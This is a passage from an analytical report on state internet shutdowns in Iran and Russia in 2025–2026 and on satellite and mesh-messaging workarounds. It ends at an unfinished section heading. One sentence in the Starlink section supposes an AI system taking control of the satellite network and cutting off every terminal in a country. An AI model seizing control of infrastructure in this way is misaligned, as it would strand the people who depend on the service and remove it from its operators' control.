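Iran had in effect switched from blocking a list of forbidden services to allowing only a list of approved ones. By late January, according to Aceto and colleagues, the approved foreign services included Google, Bing, Gmail, Apple's and Google's app stores, ChatGPT, GitHub and PlayStation. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required a VPN. WhatsApp had generally worked before the shutdown but no longer worked. On 25 and 26 January, engineers restored and blocked traffic several times a day, apparently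 while adjusting the filters. By 12 February, traffic had recovered to only 59% of its level before the shutdown.

An allowlist is a serious obstacle for VPNs. When censors block all traffic except to approved addresses, users can't reach the VPN's server, because it isn't on the list.

A second list covered people rather than services. Holders of white SIMs could again use the whole internet while others couldn't. State-aligned outlets such as Fars News and Tasnim kept posting on Telegram and X during the January blackout. The channel of Jamaran, an outlet linked to a grandson of Ayatollah Khomeini, the Islamic Republic's founder, came back on 13 January, the day the grandson condemned the protests. Filterwatch suggests that access was a reward for compliance, but one matching date is weak evidence.

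Businesses had to apply for internet access. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants proved their identity in person, registered fixed internet addresses and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. Such a scheme identifies users before they send anything, so the authorities need less skill to trace them later. It also needs clerks to run it, and in early 2026 it covered few people.

### Eighty-eight days offline

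The second shutdown began at 10.36 am on 28 February, soon after the first air strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader. Madory (2026), in *Iran’s Internet Blackout*, found that more traffic got through in the first ten days than in the same period of the January shutdown, because the lists of exceptions already existed. This traffic grew slowly through March and April.

Officials again cited national security. But in early March, a government spokesperson said access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". Javadi Yeganeh, a sociologist at Tehran University, complained that hackers were more likely to target the military officials and diplomats who kept their access than the ordinary people who lost it.

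On 14 April the government announced "Internet Pro", which let authorised businesses and other selected users buy unfiltered access. Mobile operators advertised it. It was meant for groups such as academics, registered freelancers and holders of commercial licences, according to IPinfo's *Measuring Iran's Internet Collapse*. Everyone else had the domestic network, which by then offered Google Search again. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) records that after 59 days only about 3% of the networks IODA probed were responding.

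Tiered access can weaken opposition to a shutdown even among people who dislike it. A company director with Internet Pro has less reason to lobby for reconnecting the country, and something to lose by complaining. Madory similarly argues that exceptions relieve the pressure on the government to restore service.

We can learn less about the suppression of protest from this shutdown than from January's, because Iranians were under air attack for part of it and thousands of people had died or been imprisoned since the winter. Either of these could have kept crowds off the streets.

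### Measuring a shutdown from outside

Three sources agree on when the January shutdown started but differ over what counts as its end. Aceto and colleagues put it at about ten days, from the 8th to the 18th. Jahromi and Jaskolka put it at 17 days, ending on the 25th, and VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026) gives 20 days.

Aceto and colleagues combined public data on traffic and routing with tests by volunteers, reports from people in Iran and figures from a foreign company that carries some of TIC's traffic. They dated the end of the shutdown to the first signs of recovery, although the traffic that returned on 18 January soon fell back to almost nothing. Jahromi and Jaskolka relied mainly on daily scans by Censys, a company that checks which of all internet addresses respond. The number of Iranian addresses responding began to climb on 25 January. This later date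 better reflects when someone could reach a relative abroad. The return of text messages on 15 and 16 January may matter more to an organiser trying to reach people in the next city, although the authorities could read the messages.

The dates of the wartime shutdown differ for a simpler reason, which is probably that daily scans were slow to register it. Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days from 1 March, when 99% of the Iranian addresses on Censys's list had stopped answering, and they read a smaller drop on 28 February as a partial cut. But hourly traffic data show that the country was almost entirely offline on 28 February. NetBlocks, another monitoring group, counted 2,093 hours, or a little over 87 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). The usual figure of 88 days includes both the first day and the last.

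Jahromi and Jaskolka also found that the scans could be badly misleading. About 935,000 Iranian addresses answered before the January shutdown, and fewer than 4,000 on the worst day in March. After each shutdown ended, the number rose to more than 3.3 million, which would wrongly suggest that Iran was three and a half times better connected than before.

To find out why, they sent a standard query to all 256 addresses in each of 20 blocks. At four of their five test locations, about 93% of the addresses answered, including some that no device can have because networks reserve them for technical purposes. Every answer consisted of the same 46 bytes. When the researchers asked about a made-up name instead, none of the addresses returned that answer. They concluded that equipment at Iran's gateway was producing the replies itself. It is unknown whether anyone set it up to deceive observers,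 but a researcher who trusted the scans would have reported a recovery in April and May, while the country was still cut off.

Some Iranian services that seemed to survive the shutdown had never been behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, a hosting company, stayed visible because about 98% of the routes to it led through computers abroad. SabaIdea, a video company, had 15 address blocks, five of which used addresses shared with a British content delivery network. TIC couldn't block those addresses without disrupting the network's other customers. These arrangements kept a few websites visible from abroad but didn't give ordinary Iranians access to the internet outside the country.

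### The cost of a long shutdown

Filterwatch cites an estimate that the January shutdown cost the economy 5 trillion tomans a day, or about $33 million at the market exchange rate of the time (roughly 150,000 tomans to the dollar). OPB reports that Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, put the direct cost of the wartime shutdown at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at probably twice that. FactNameh, an Iranian fact-checking group, estimated about $40 million.

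Over 88 days, direct losses at Kolahi's rate come to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion. Indirect losses at twice that rate bring the total to between $8 billion and $11 billion. The OECD's minimum estimate for the cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown was about $90 million. The Iranian figures are rough because inflation, bombing and an American blockade of Iran's ports were also hurting the same businesses.

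The communications minister said about 10 million Iranians had jobs that depended on the internet, and the government acknowledged that many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks without it. Some users called their situation "solitary confinement", as New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* reports.

Hall and colleagues observed that few censors can keep a country disconnected for long, but Iran did so for nearly three months. According to NetBlocks, no other country has stayed disconnected longer, although Madory notes that Libya's 2011 shutdown lasted almost six months. The domestic network and the lists of exceptions made this possible by protecting banks, state bodies and favoured companies from the worst effects. War gave the government a justification it would have lacked in peacetime.

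### The order to reconnect

President Masoud Pezeshkian had promised a freer internet in his campaign, but he couldn't restore access alone. A government task force on cyberspace first voted to return access to its pre-war state, The National's *Iran president orders end to months-long internet blackout* (2026) reports. On 25 May, Pezeshkian ordered the communications ministry to restore access to its pre-January level, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day blackout* (2026).

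Hardliners tried to have the vote annulled (Porter, *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout*, 2026). The Revolutionary Guards objected on security grounds, and an administrative court reportedly suspended the measure (VOA, *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country*, 2026). Traffic still started to return on 26 May. A single gateway makes a shutdown easy to carry out, but factions can still fight over who orders it.

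Jahromi and Jaskolka were testing one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks about twice a day at the time. The share that answered rose from about 2% to 10.5% within 18 hours. Tests from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York showed the same 430 or so blocks changing, so engineers had evidently changed the rules at one central point. The 10.5% doesn't measure how many people were back online, because many of the addresses would never have answered.

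Internet access returned only partially. The Miami Herald reported that Kentik found traffic still below 10% of its earlier level just after the order. On 5 June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported that connections were extremely slow, many platforms were still blocked, and the VPNs people had relied on were now useless or too expensive.

In October 2026 a government spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, admitted that state agencies sometimes slowed the internet on purpose, which she blamed on wartime conditions. That month, the two largest mobile operators announced price rises of up to 40%. Freedom House, an American group, gave Iran 9 out of 100 for internet freedom.

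The government is also trying to make tiered access permanent. Lawmakers have received a draft bill that would tighten censorship and limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. Critics compare it with an earlier bill that was so controversial its backers dropped it. Officials are also considering a scheme to keep researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs connected during future shutdowns, according to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink*, which cites Al Jazeera. The same plans might unblock WhatsApp and Google's app store, while YouTube and Telegram would have to accept government conditions.

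## Russia in 2025 and 2026: allowing only approved services

Since May 2025 Russia has regularly cut mobile internet in one region after another. From that autumn, people could often still pay a bill, call a taxi or order groceries by phone during a shutdown, because operators let through traffic to an allowlist of approved Russian services. Russian officials drew up the allowlist while most connections still worked, whereas Iran introduced its lists of approved users and services after taking almost the whole country offline.

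### Why an allowlist is cheaper than a blackout

In an example with invented numbers, a full mobile shutdown costs a region 100 million roubles a day, and the services on the allowlist account for 80 million of that. Keeping those services running cuts the cost to 20 million a day, so officials willing to accept a total loss of 500 million could keep up the shutdown for 25 days instead of 5. The real saving depends on how well the listed services work when everything around them is off.

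An allowlist may also cause less anger than a shutdown, because people who can still buy food and get paid have less reason to join a protest. In the threshold model, anger can offset much of a shutdown's effect.

### Filtering devices inside the operators' networks

Iran can discard traffic at one gateway, but Russia has thousands of privately owned internet providers. Officials used to give these providers a register of banned sites and let each choose how to block those sites, so blocking was uneven. A law signed in May 2019 made providers install state-supplied equipment for deep packet inspection, known by the Russian initials TSPU. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, distributes the devices, tells providers where to put them and controls what the devices block. It can therefore block a site nationwide without asking providers to do anything.

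*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) describes how the devices behave, based on traffic sent through home connections in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk. The devices handle the traffic itself rather than a copy, so they can alter or drop packets. If the unencrypted server name at the start of a connection is on the blocking list, the device typically turns the server's reply into an instruction to close the connection. For a few sites, it lets five to eight more packets through and then drops everything, which a user could easily mistake for a fault.

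The researchers sent thousands of forbidden requests, and the devices missed at most 2.2% of any type of request. At two of the three providers, the miss rate was below 0.3% because the traffic passed through more than one device. The providers' own filters did much worse. Of 10,000 domains recently added to the register, one provider's filter blocked 1,302 and another's blocked 3,943.

The team also found more than a million internet addresses behind the devices, in 650 networks. For about 70% of these addresses, the device was at most two network steps from the user. Coverage has probably grown since 2022. DEF CON's *TSPU* (2025), a summary of a hacking conference talk, rates the system on a par with China's and explains that cheaper computing made it practical to filter so close to users. In October 2026 the digital ministry was considering a plan to send all foreign traffic through the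 devices and limit how much of it people could use, according to Совершенно секретно's *В России могут ввести лимиты на зарубежный интернет-трафик* (2026).

### From local shutdowns to a national list

Mobile shutdowns depend more on the operators. According to Astera's *Белые списки*, a guide for businesses, the operator passes requests to listed addresses and blocks the rest. Operators get their orders from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. ua.news' *The Russian Federal Security Service (FSB) acknowledged the existence of a government* reports that the FSB cited an unpublished government resolution of 11 September 2025 in a lawsuit by 24 residents of the Volgograd region. Under a procedure agreed with the FSB, three big mobile companies may not disclose their dealings with the agency.

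OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), by a Polish state research centre, counts 69 internet shutdowns in Russia in May 2025 and 655 in June. The #KeepItOn coalition counted only 313 worldwide that year, so the two sources must define a shutdown differently. The ninefold rise from May to June is better evidence than either total because it comes from a single series.

Meduza's *Russia prepares 'white list' of essential services to keep online* (2025) reported that the digital ministry and the operators agreed in August 2025 to keep essential services running, including cash machines. The ministry published the first list on 5 September. Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025) reported that it included government services, online marketplaces, the Mir payment system and Max, a state-backed messenger, but not WhatsApp. By December the authorities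 had used the allowlist in at least 30 regions.

The list had more than 500 services by spring 2026. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026) describes one batch that included a pro-Kremlin broadcaster's channel, a supermarket chain and a group that searches for missing people. A federal ministry must propose a company for the list, the security agencies must approve it, and the company must keep all its computers in Russia, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026).

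Moscow had largely avoided mobile shutdowns until March 2026, when one lasted from the 6th to the 24th. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) cites data from the monitoring firm Vigo showing that by July, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions. The figure was about 49% in Moscow and its region, and about 12% in the Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions, which border Ukraine.

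Counts for late 2026 vary widely. The VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). In November, ua.news reported in *W Buriacji dostęp do mobilnego internetu będzie blokowany do końca wojny* that 60–70 of the 89 regions Russia claims had mobile restrictions every day. Amnezia may have missed many local cuts.

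The shutdowns mostly affect mobile connections, and wired internet usually stays on. When the ministry announced restrictions in central Moscow for two summits on 27–29 October, it said Wi-Fi and voice calls would keep working, according to Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026). Some critics expect officials to extend the allowlist to home connections, a possibility Global Voices' *Inside-net* (2025) raised soon after the first list appeared. On 23 November people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with both mobile and home internet, but Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gave no cause.

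### Moving people to Max

The authorities gradually made foreign messengers less useful. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin signed a law that barred state bodies and many businesses from using them to contact customers. Voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram began to fail in August. By October the authorities had partly blocked both apps, and operators had stopped delivering the codes people need to register new accounts.

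Russian authorities widely disrupted Telegram in March 2026 and then blocked it. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) put Telegram's audience at more than 95 million. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* calls Telegram the last "Western" messenger at that point, which suggests that WhatsApp was already largely unusable. Telegram's owner, Pavel Durov, said nearly 65 million people in Russia still used it every day after the block. Durov had an interest in reporting a high figure, and his figure counts daily users rather than total audience, so comparing it with OSW's doesn't show how many people left.

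Max belongs to VK, which runs Russia's largest social network. Since September 2025, sellers have had to install it on every new phone, tablet, computer and smart television, and officials have pressed public employees, schools and universities to use it. More than 55 million people had registered by November 2025. Most used it for voice calls, which no longer worked on its foreign rivals. A survey suggested that fewer than 6 million followed its channels.

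OSW reports that Max can by default access a phone's camera, microphone, location, contacts and unsent drafts, and that its owners cooperate fully with the security services. During a shutdown, a family can keep in touch on Max, but people using it to plan a protest would have to assume that the FSB could read their messages. Ordinary phone calls carry a similar risk, and Russians have been making more of them.

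### Failures, leaks and complaints

A listed app can fail because it depends on something unlisted, so its front page may load while its payment form or map doesn't. Aris reports that in late July 2026, Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, wouldn't load on any of the four big mobile networks under allowlist restrictions. Operators also add their own partners to the allowlist, so what people can reach depends on which operator they use.

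As in Iran, the allowlist blocks VPNs unless they run on approved servers. The FSB has complained that some approved companies' infrastructure hosts VPNs and banned content. In August 2026, the Digital Development Ministry began cracking down on allowlisted sites that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

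VPNs are more useful on wired connections and when there is no shutdown. In March 2025, 36% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they used one, up 11 percentage points in a year. During that year, Roskomnadzor slowed YouTube. The site's traffic fell by 80%, but its monthly audience fell only from 96 million to just under 90 million. Many viewers had probably switched to VPNs, which would make their traffic look foreign. This resembles the gateway effect that followed China's Instagram block, although Russia slowed YouTube gradually.

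An attempt to block VPN traffic in spring 2026 also disrupted banking apps and state services. The government then told the companies that people needed most, such as Yandex, VK and the online marketplace Ozon, to refuse customers who had a VPN switched on. It reportedly threatened to remove the companies from the allowlist if they didn't comply. An allowlist can give officials power over the approved companies as well as over users.

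Businesses still lose money. The Moscow shutdown disrupted the metro, grocery shops and public toilets. SberMobile, a smaller operator, reported that its customers used 22% less mobile data nationally in the first half of 2026, and about 40% less in some regions. The industry as a whole expected a fall of 5–10% by the end of the year, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile data traffic falls in Russia after internet restrictions*.

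Russian soldiers in Ukraine objected to the Telegram block because many units used the app in their work. Pro-war bloggers and soldiers' families also relied on it to criticise how commanders ran the war. OSW warns that if the government closed such channels, it would know less about morale and antagonise organised people with combat experience.

Schoolchildren, lifestyle bloggers, pro-war reporters and regional governors complained, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026). People went back to cash and paper maps. One man in the Vologda region told Newsweek that he renamed his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother.

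Putin responded by trying to make the shutdowns easier to live with. The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders FSB and Government to Make Critical Services Available* (2026) reports that he told officials to keep health services, the government portal and electronic payments working. He had defended the shutdowns in April as protection against "terrorist attacks".

### No uprising has tested the system

Russia had no mass uprising in 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether the allowlist would stop one. The lack of an uprising is weak evidence that the allowlist works, because police were already arresting people for small protests and many opposition organisers were in prison or abroad.

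Protesters might also find ways to use approved services. During the lockdowns of April 2020, Russians held virtual rallies by pinning comments to government buildings in Yandex's map and navigation apps. Yandex deleted many of the comments, but strangers could briefly see one another's complaints. An organiser with a home connection and a VPN could reach more people today, but not people already in the street with only a phone.

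In a crisis, officials might block approved services too. Iran had a domestic network that could have kept banks and shops running in January 2026, but the authorities shut down much of that as well. If Russia's government feared for its survival, it might cut off Max and ordinary calls, and lose the savings the allowlist was meant to bring.

### Stopping drones or stopping dissent

Russian officials say the mobile shutdowns are meant to hinder Ukrainian drones. There is good evidence that the threat is real. Since 2024, Russian forces have increasingly found Russian SIM cards in drones they shot down, which can let a drone send back its position and even live video over the mobile network. Shutdowns rose sharply in June 2025, the month Ukraine launched drones from lorries near several Russian air bases, and restrictions have been heaviest in the regions bordering Ukraine. *How Far Will the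 Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) also links the tighter controls to the effort against drones. But it is unclear how many attacks the shutdowns have prevented.

Critics infer that the restrictions are also meant to stop Russians from organising and to cut them off from independent news. They point to Buryatia, about 4,500 km from Ukraine, which plans to restrict mobile internet until the war ends although it has never declared a drone alert. But Buryatia may have a security reason. Its head cites the attack on an air base in neighbouring Irkutsk, and the region makes drones for the army, which could make it a target.

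The treatment of messengers is stronger evidence for the critics. Slowing WhatsApp on home connections does not stop drones, and officials justified the restrictions mainly as a measure against fraud. Yet Russia's central bank found that nearly half of fraud cases involved ordinary calls and text messages, and only 16% messaging apps. Members of parliament openly said the restrictions would help Max. InternetUA's *ФСБ перебирає контроль над доступом до інтернету в Росії* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that the FSB worried about Telegram as a tool for both the opposition and people planning attacks. No published order gives preventing protest as the reason for the mobile shutdowns, so the critics' case is based on the pattern of restrictions and on what insiders have told reporters.

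Both purposes could be real, and the same equipment serves either. Sergey Anokhin, who runs the mobile operator VimpelCom, has proposed giving full access to any subscriber whom an operator can confidently identify as a person rather than a drone. Officials' response could help distinguish the two purposes. If the government adopted the proposal, the drone threat would no longer justify keeping ordinary users on an allowlist.

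Russian officials are preparing a national register of mobile devices, partly to stop people from using SIM cards to control drones. Operators will cut off unregistered phones from April 2027, according to ua.news' *W Rosji zaczną odłączać niezarejestrowane smartfony od sieci komórkowej*. The FSB and several other agencies will also be able to block any registered phone without a court order and conceal that they have done so.

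## Satellite links, phone-to-phone messaging and shortwave radio as ways round a shutdown

Iran's gateway and Russia's filtering devices can only stop traffic that passes through them. Messages sent by satellite or directly between phones bypass them, as do shortwave broadcasts from abroad. To stop these, a government has to jam the signal (transmit radio noise that drowns it out), find the equipment, or pressure its suppliers.

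### Starlink terminals in Iran

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Customers connect through a terminal, a dish about the size of a pizza box. In 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death, Musk announced that the service was available in Iran. The government had never licensed it, so activists began smuggling terminals into the country. Lawfare, citing the New York Times, reports that an exemption from US sanctions helped them, and that about 50,000 terminals were in Iran by January 2026.

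Iran has about 92 million people, so the estimated 50,000 satellite terminals there amount to one for every 1,840 people. Cockayne (2026) gives a lower estimate of just over 30,000 users, or about one for every 3,000 people. A terminal cost more than $1,000 on the black market, about two months' average income, so owners often shared the connection with neighbours. If each of the 50,000 terminals served 20 people, a million Iranians could have got online, or about 1% of the population.

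That was enough to get evidence to the rest of the world, including videos of body bags and of relatives searching for the dead. But a protester with a terminal could hardly use it to coordinate with others in the city when almost everyone else was offline.

### Why jamming is local

A Starlink terminal aims a narrow beam at a satellite and picks up little from other directions. A jammer therefore has to be very close to the terminal and powerful enough to get its noise into the antenna, the military analyst Thomas Withington says in Pultarova and Kim (2026), *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People*.

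A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, which gives a nearby jammer an advantage over a satellite. As a simplified example, suppose a satellite 550 km away and a jammer on the ground 10 km away send equal power towards a terminal. The jammer's noise arrives (550/10)² = 3,025 times stronger than the satellite's signal. But if the terminal is 10,000 times less sensitive to signals from the side than to those from the satellite, it still receives the satellite's signal about three times more strongly than the noise. The jammer drowns out the satellite only within 5.5 km, where (550/5.5)² = 10,000. Doubling that range takes four times the power, and hills and buildings shorten it.

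Volodymyr Stepanets, who has advised Ukraine's military on Starlink, says that even Russia's large and expensive jammers affect a zone only about 10 km across, or 79 km². Covering Tehran would take at least nine such jammers, and covering all of Iran about 21,000. Stepanets adds that Ukrainian forces can find and destroy jammers so close to the front, which Iran's protesters couldn't do.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an easier target. A terminal uses GPS to find its location, choose a satellite and keep accurate time, but GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A jammer can drown them out or imitate them (spoofing). bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes data from one terminal in Iran that detected false GPS signals. The terminal lost 20% of its data packets and never established a stable connection in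 24 minutes.

SpaceX had already faced this problem in Ukraine, where it developed a way for terminals to get their position and the time from Starlink's own satellites. Stepanets believes terminals in Iran were using it too. An Iranian users' group, NasNet, told Cockayne that a software update had cut packet loss to 10%, though connections were still unstable and the authorities kept changing their methods.

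Published figures for the damage vary widely. Euronews (2026), citing Filterwatch, reports losses of up to 40% in parts of Tehran. Aceto and colleagues report losses of up to 80% in some areas for some of the time, with little or no effect elsewhere. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces the 80% figure to an interview on 10 January, in which the digital-rights specialist Amir Rashidi passed on reports from anonymous users. Those reports are weak evidence about a whole city, though the figure may be right for those users. Rashidi later said Starlink was still working.

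A satellite terminal can still communicate when 80% of its packets are lost. Each packet then needs five attempts on average, so a short text will probably arrive late, but a video call will fail.

### Finding the owners

Searching for terminals may have been more useful to Iran's government than jamming them. A terminal has to transmit to work, so security forces with the right receiver can detect it. It also needs a clear view of the sky, which makes it hard to hide. The authorities flew drones over houses to look for dishes, and reports emerged on 20 January that they had arrested 14 young protesters in a villa outside Tehran where the group had gathered to use Starlink.

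Owning a terminal can bring a prison sentence of six months to two years, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years. Pultarova and Kim report that the authorities can also treat using a terminal as espionage, which carries the death penalty. Sharing a terminal lowers the cost, but each extra user could inform on the owner.

In November 2025 Iran told a panel of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, that it was struggling to locate and disable Starlink terminals, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). Iran wanted the United States and Norway, where Starlink has its international registration, to make the company block them. The US delegation had earlier replied that smuggling was a matter for Iran's border control. A country on better terms with the United States might have got a different answer.

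### One company's decision

SpaceX sided with the protesters in Iran and gave them its satellite service free from 13 January. Its customers in Ukraine had already learned how much their access depended on the company's goodwill.

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops advancing on Russian-held Kherson used Starlink to connect their commanders, drones and artillery. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson and part of Donetsk. Three people familiar with the order said staff switched off at least 100 terminals in response. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result.

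The three people thought Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but didn't identify any errors, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The military effect is also uncertain, since Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson within weeks. Users in different places remembered outages lasting several hours or several days.

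Soldiers at the front couldn't tell at the time whether a fault, sabotage or a decision had caused the outage. The shutdown also required few people to cooperate. In Reuters' account, one man gave an order to one office, thousands of kilometres from anyone it affected. By contrast, Myanmar's generals needed soldiers in several data centres to turn off the internet, and Iran's government needed a state company and the mobile operators.

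Myanmar's resistance also depends on Starlink. Armed groups, clinics and aid workers use smuggled terminals where the junta has cut other networks. Criminal gangs use them too, to run online fraud from guarded compounds near the Thai border. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected fraud compounds, which shows that the company can identify thousands of terminals in a war zone and switch them off remotely. Legitimate users nearby have to trust SpaceX to distinguish their terminals from the gangs'.

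Customers have few alternatives to Starlink. By January 2026 SpaceX had more than 9,400 Starlink satellites in orbit, compared with about 650 for its nearest rival, OneWeb, whose terminals are also harder to set up. Poland, which has bought about half of Ukraine's terminals, uses several satellite systems so that it can switch if one fails, but a protester with one smuggled dish can't switch. If a ruler won over the operator, or an AI system gained control of its network, every terminal in a country could stop working at once.

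### Satellites that connect to ordinary phones

Direct-to-phone service would remove the need to smuggle anything, because the satellite acts as a mobile mast for phones people already own. The American operator T-Mobile launched such a service with Starlink in July 2025, mainly for text messages, and Ukraine's Kyivstar followed that November. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone in Iran could use direct-to-phone service during the January shutdown.

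Satellite services that connect directly to phones have mostly used frequencies that belong to a local mobile operator, whose customers connect to the satellites as they would to its masts. Iran's operators would be unlikely to agree to this. SpaceX has since agreed to buy its own frequencies, which could make it less dependent on local operators, but phones need chips that can use those frequencies.

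Direct-to-phone service is probably also easier to jam than a link to a dish. A phone's small antenna picks up signals from nearly every direction, so it lacks most of the protection that the 10,000-fold difference gave the terminal in the example above. A government could use its own mobile masts to transmit noise on the same frequencies. A satellite can also carry far less traffic than a city's masts, so the service would suit short messages better than video.

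### How mesh messaging works

Mesh messaging relays messages from phone to phone without a network operator, usually over Bluetooth, the short-range radio built into most phones. The best-known current app is Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in July 2025. According to its project page, a message can make at most seven hops from one phone to the next.

Bluetooth reaches a few dozen metres, according to heise online's *Bitchat is Jack Dorsey's internet-free messaging app*. Seven hops take a message 210 metres if the phones are 30 metres apart, or 350 metres if they are 50 metres apart. A person walking at 5 km/h with the message stored on their phone carries it 350 metres in just over four minutes and 5 km in an hour.

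For this reason, mesh applications also store messages and pass them on when new phones come into range. Everyone with the application in effect becomes a courier, as some of Solidarity's members were, but without having to know what they are carrying. Delivery is slow, however. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic (2026) report in *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* that a message in Anix, an experimental system designed for shutdowns, may take close to a day to reach 90% of the network. That would be fast enough to announce tomorrow's march, but too slow to redirect a march away from a police line.

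Dense crowds cause a different problem. The simplest method is to copy every message to every phone in range, but when many phones are packed together their transmissions collide. Amigo, another experimental system, divides the area into a grid and lets one phone in each cell pass messages on for the rest. In simulations based on protesters' movements in Hong Kong, it could deliver about as many messages as simple copying with a fraction of the transmissions, though it performed poorly with some patterns of movement. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic modified it to also take account of congestion and of who tended to meet whom, and their version delivered as many messages or slightly more through notably fewer phones. None of these systems has been tested in a real crackdown, where phone batteries die and people flee.

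### How many people need the application

Aceto and colleagues report that Iranians downloaded Noghteha, a Persian version of Bitchat, more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January 2026. The country went offline on the evening of the 8th, so many of the downloads may have come in the last hours before the shutdown, or the download tracker may have logged them late.

The 72,000 downloads amount to about 0.08% of the population. In a dense crowd with one person per square metre, about 2,800 people stand within 30 metres of any phone, and at that rate only about two of them would have the application. For a network of randomly scattered phones to connect over long distances, each phone needs about four or five others in the network within range, so this crowd would contain many small clusters that couldn't reach each other. In an ordinary neighbourhood with 10,000 people per square kilometre,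 only 28 people are within range of a phone, and probably none of them would have the application.

Protesters are more likely than other people to install a mesh messaging app, so a real crowd would do better than the calculation implies. The calculation still suggests that a mesh works best among people who have already gathered, and poorly for persuading people across a city to gather.

In Uganda, the opposition leader Bobi Wine urged his supporters to download Bitchat before the presidential election of 15 January 2026, when they expected a shutdown. The government did cut the internet. Torpey's *Jack Dorsey's Bitchat Sees Downloads Spike in Uganda Over Internet Shutdown Worries* reports that a Bitchat developer claimed hundreds of thousands of Android installations, or about 1% of the population. But Particle.news' *Ugandans Download Offline Messaging App Bitchat as Election Blackout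 Takes Hold* cites an estimate of just over 28,000 for the year from the app-tracking company Apptopia. In the imaginary crowd, each phone would have about 28 others within range by the developer's figure, enough for a working mesh, but fewer than two by Apptopia's. The developer had an interest in a high number, and Apptopia may have missed copies that people got outside the official stores.

*Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025) notes that protesters in Nepal also used Bitchat in September 2025. Nepal never cut the whole internet, and Bitchat can also send messages over an ordinary internet connection, so downloads there don't show that people relied on Bluetooth.

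### Blocking a mesh

Uganda's government said before the election that it was preparing countermeasures against Bitchat, according to ForkLog. A Ugandan IT task force later reportedly claimed to have blocked the app by blocking Bluetooth. Aceto and colleagues found no technical details or independent confirmation of this claim.

Jamming Bluetooth messages between phones is plausible in one place but not across a country. If two phones are 10 metres apart, a jammer 500 metres away needs (500/10)² = 2,500 times a phone's power for its noise to arrive as strongly as the phone's signal. Phones use roughly 10 milliwatts for Bluetooth, so the jammer needs about 25 watts, which a van could easily supply. Such a jammer could disrupt a rally, but it would cover less than 1 km². Kampala alone would need about 240 jammers, and they would also disrupt wireless headphones and much of the city's Wi-Fi.

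Governments can do more by putting pressure on the companies that distribute the software. Apple removed Bitchat from its store in China in April 2026 at the request of the internet regulator. In July, protesters in Delhi turned to it when they lost internet access at their protest site, and more than 330,000 people in India used it on one day. India's government ordered GitHub to remove the code, and by 3 October both Apple and Google had removed the app from their Indian stores. Bitchat's developers had meanwhile added a way for Android users to pass the app from phone to phone. That gets round the stores, but users can't verify ready-made copies from elsewhere, as Bitchat's project page warns, so a police force could hand out an altered one.

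Spying on a mesh may also be more useful to the police than blocking it. Bitchat was released without an outside security review, and within weeks researchers found critical flaws, including one that let an attacker impersonate another user. Bitchat also gives each phone a lasting identifier that nearby radios can pick up, so an officer who recorded the identifiers at a demonstration might recognise the same phones at a checkpoint a week later. Noghteha is harder to judge because its developers haven't published the code.

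The developers of Bridgefy, an older application, promoted it as "the protest app", but researchers found serious vulnerabilities in it. In late 2025 its website still advertised it for use at protests, according to *Distributed Accountability in Democracy*. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of Ugandans who oppose an oil pipeline, points out that existing mesh applications also need mass adoption, which a small group of activists can't provide.

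### Soviet jamming of shortwave radio

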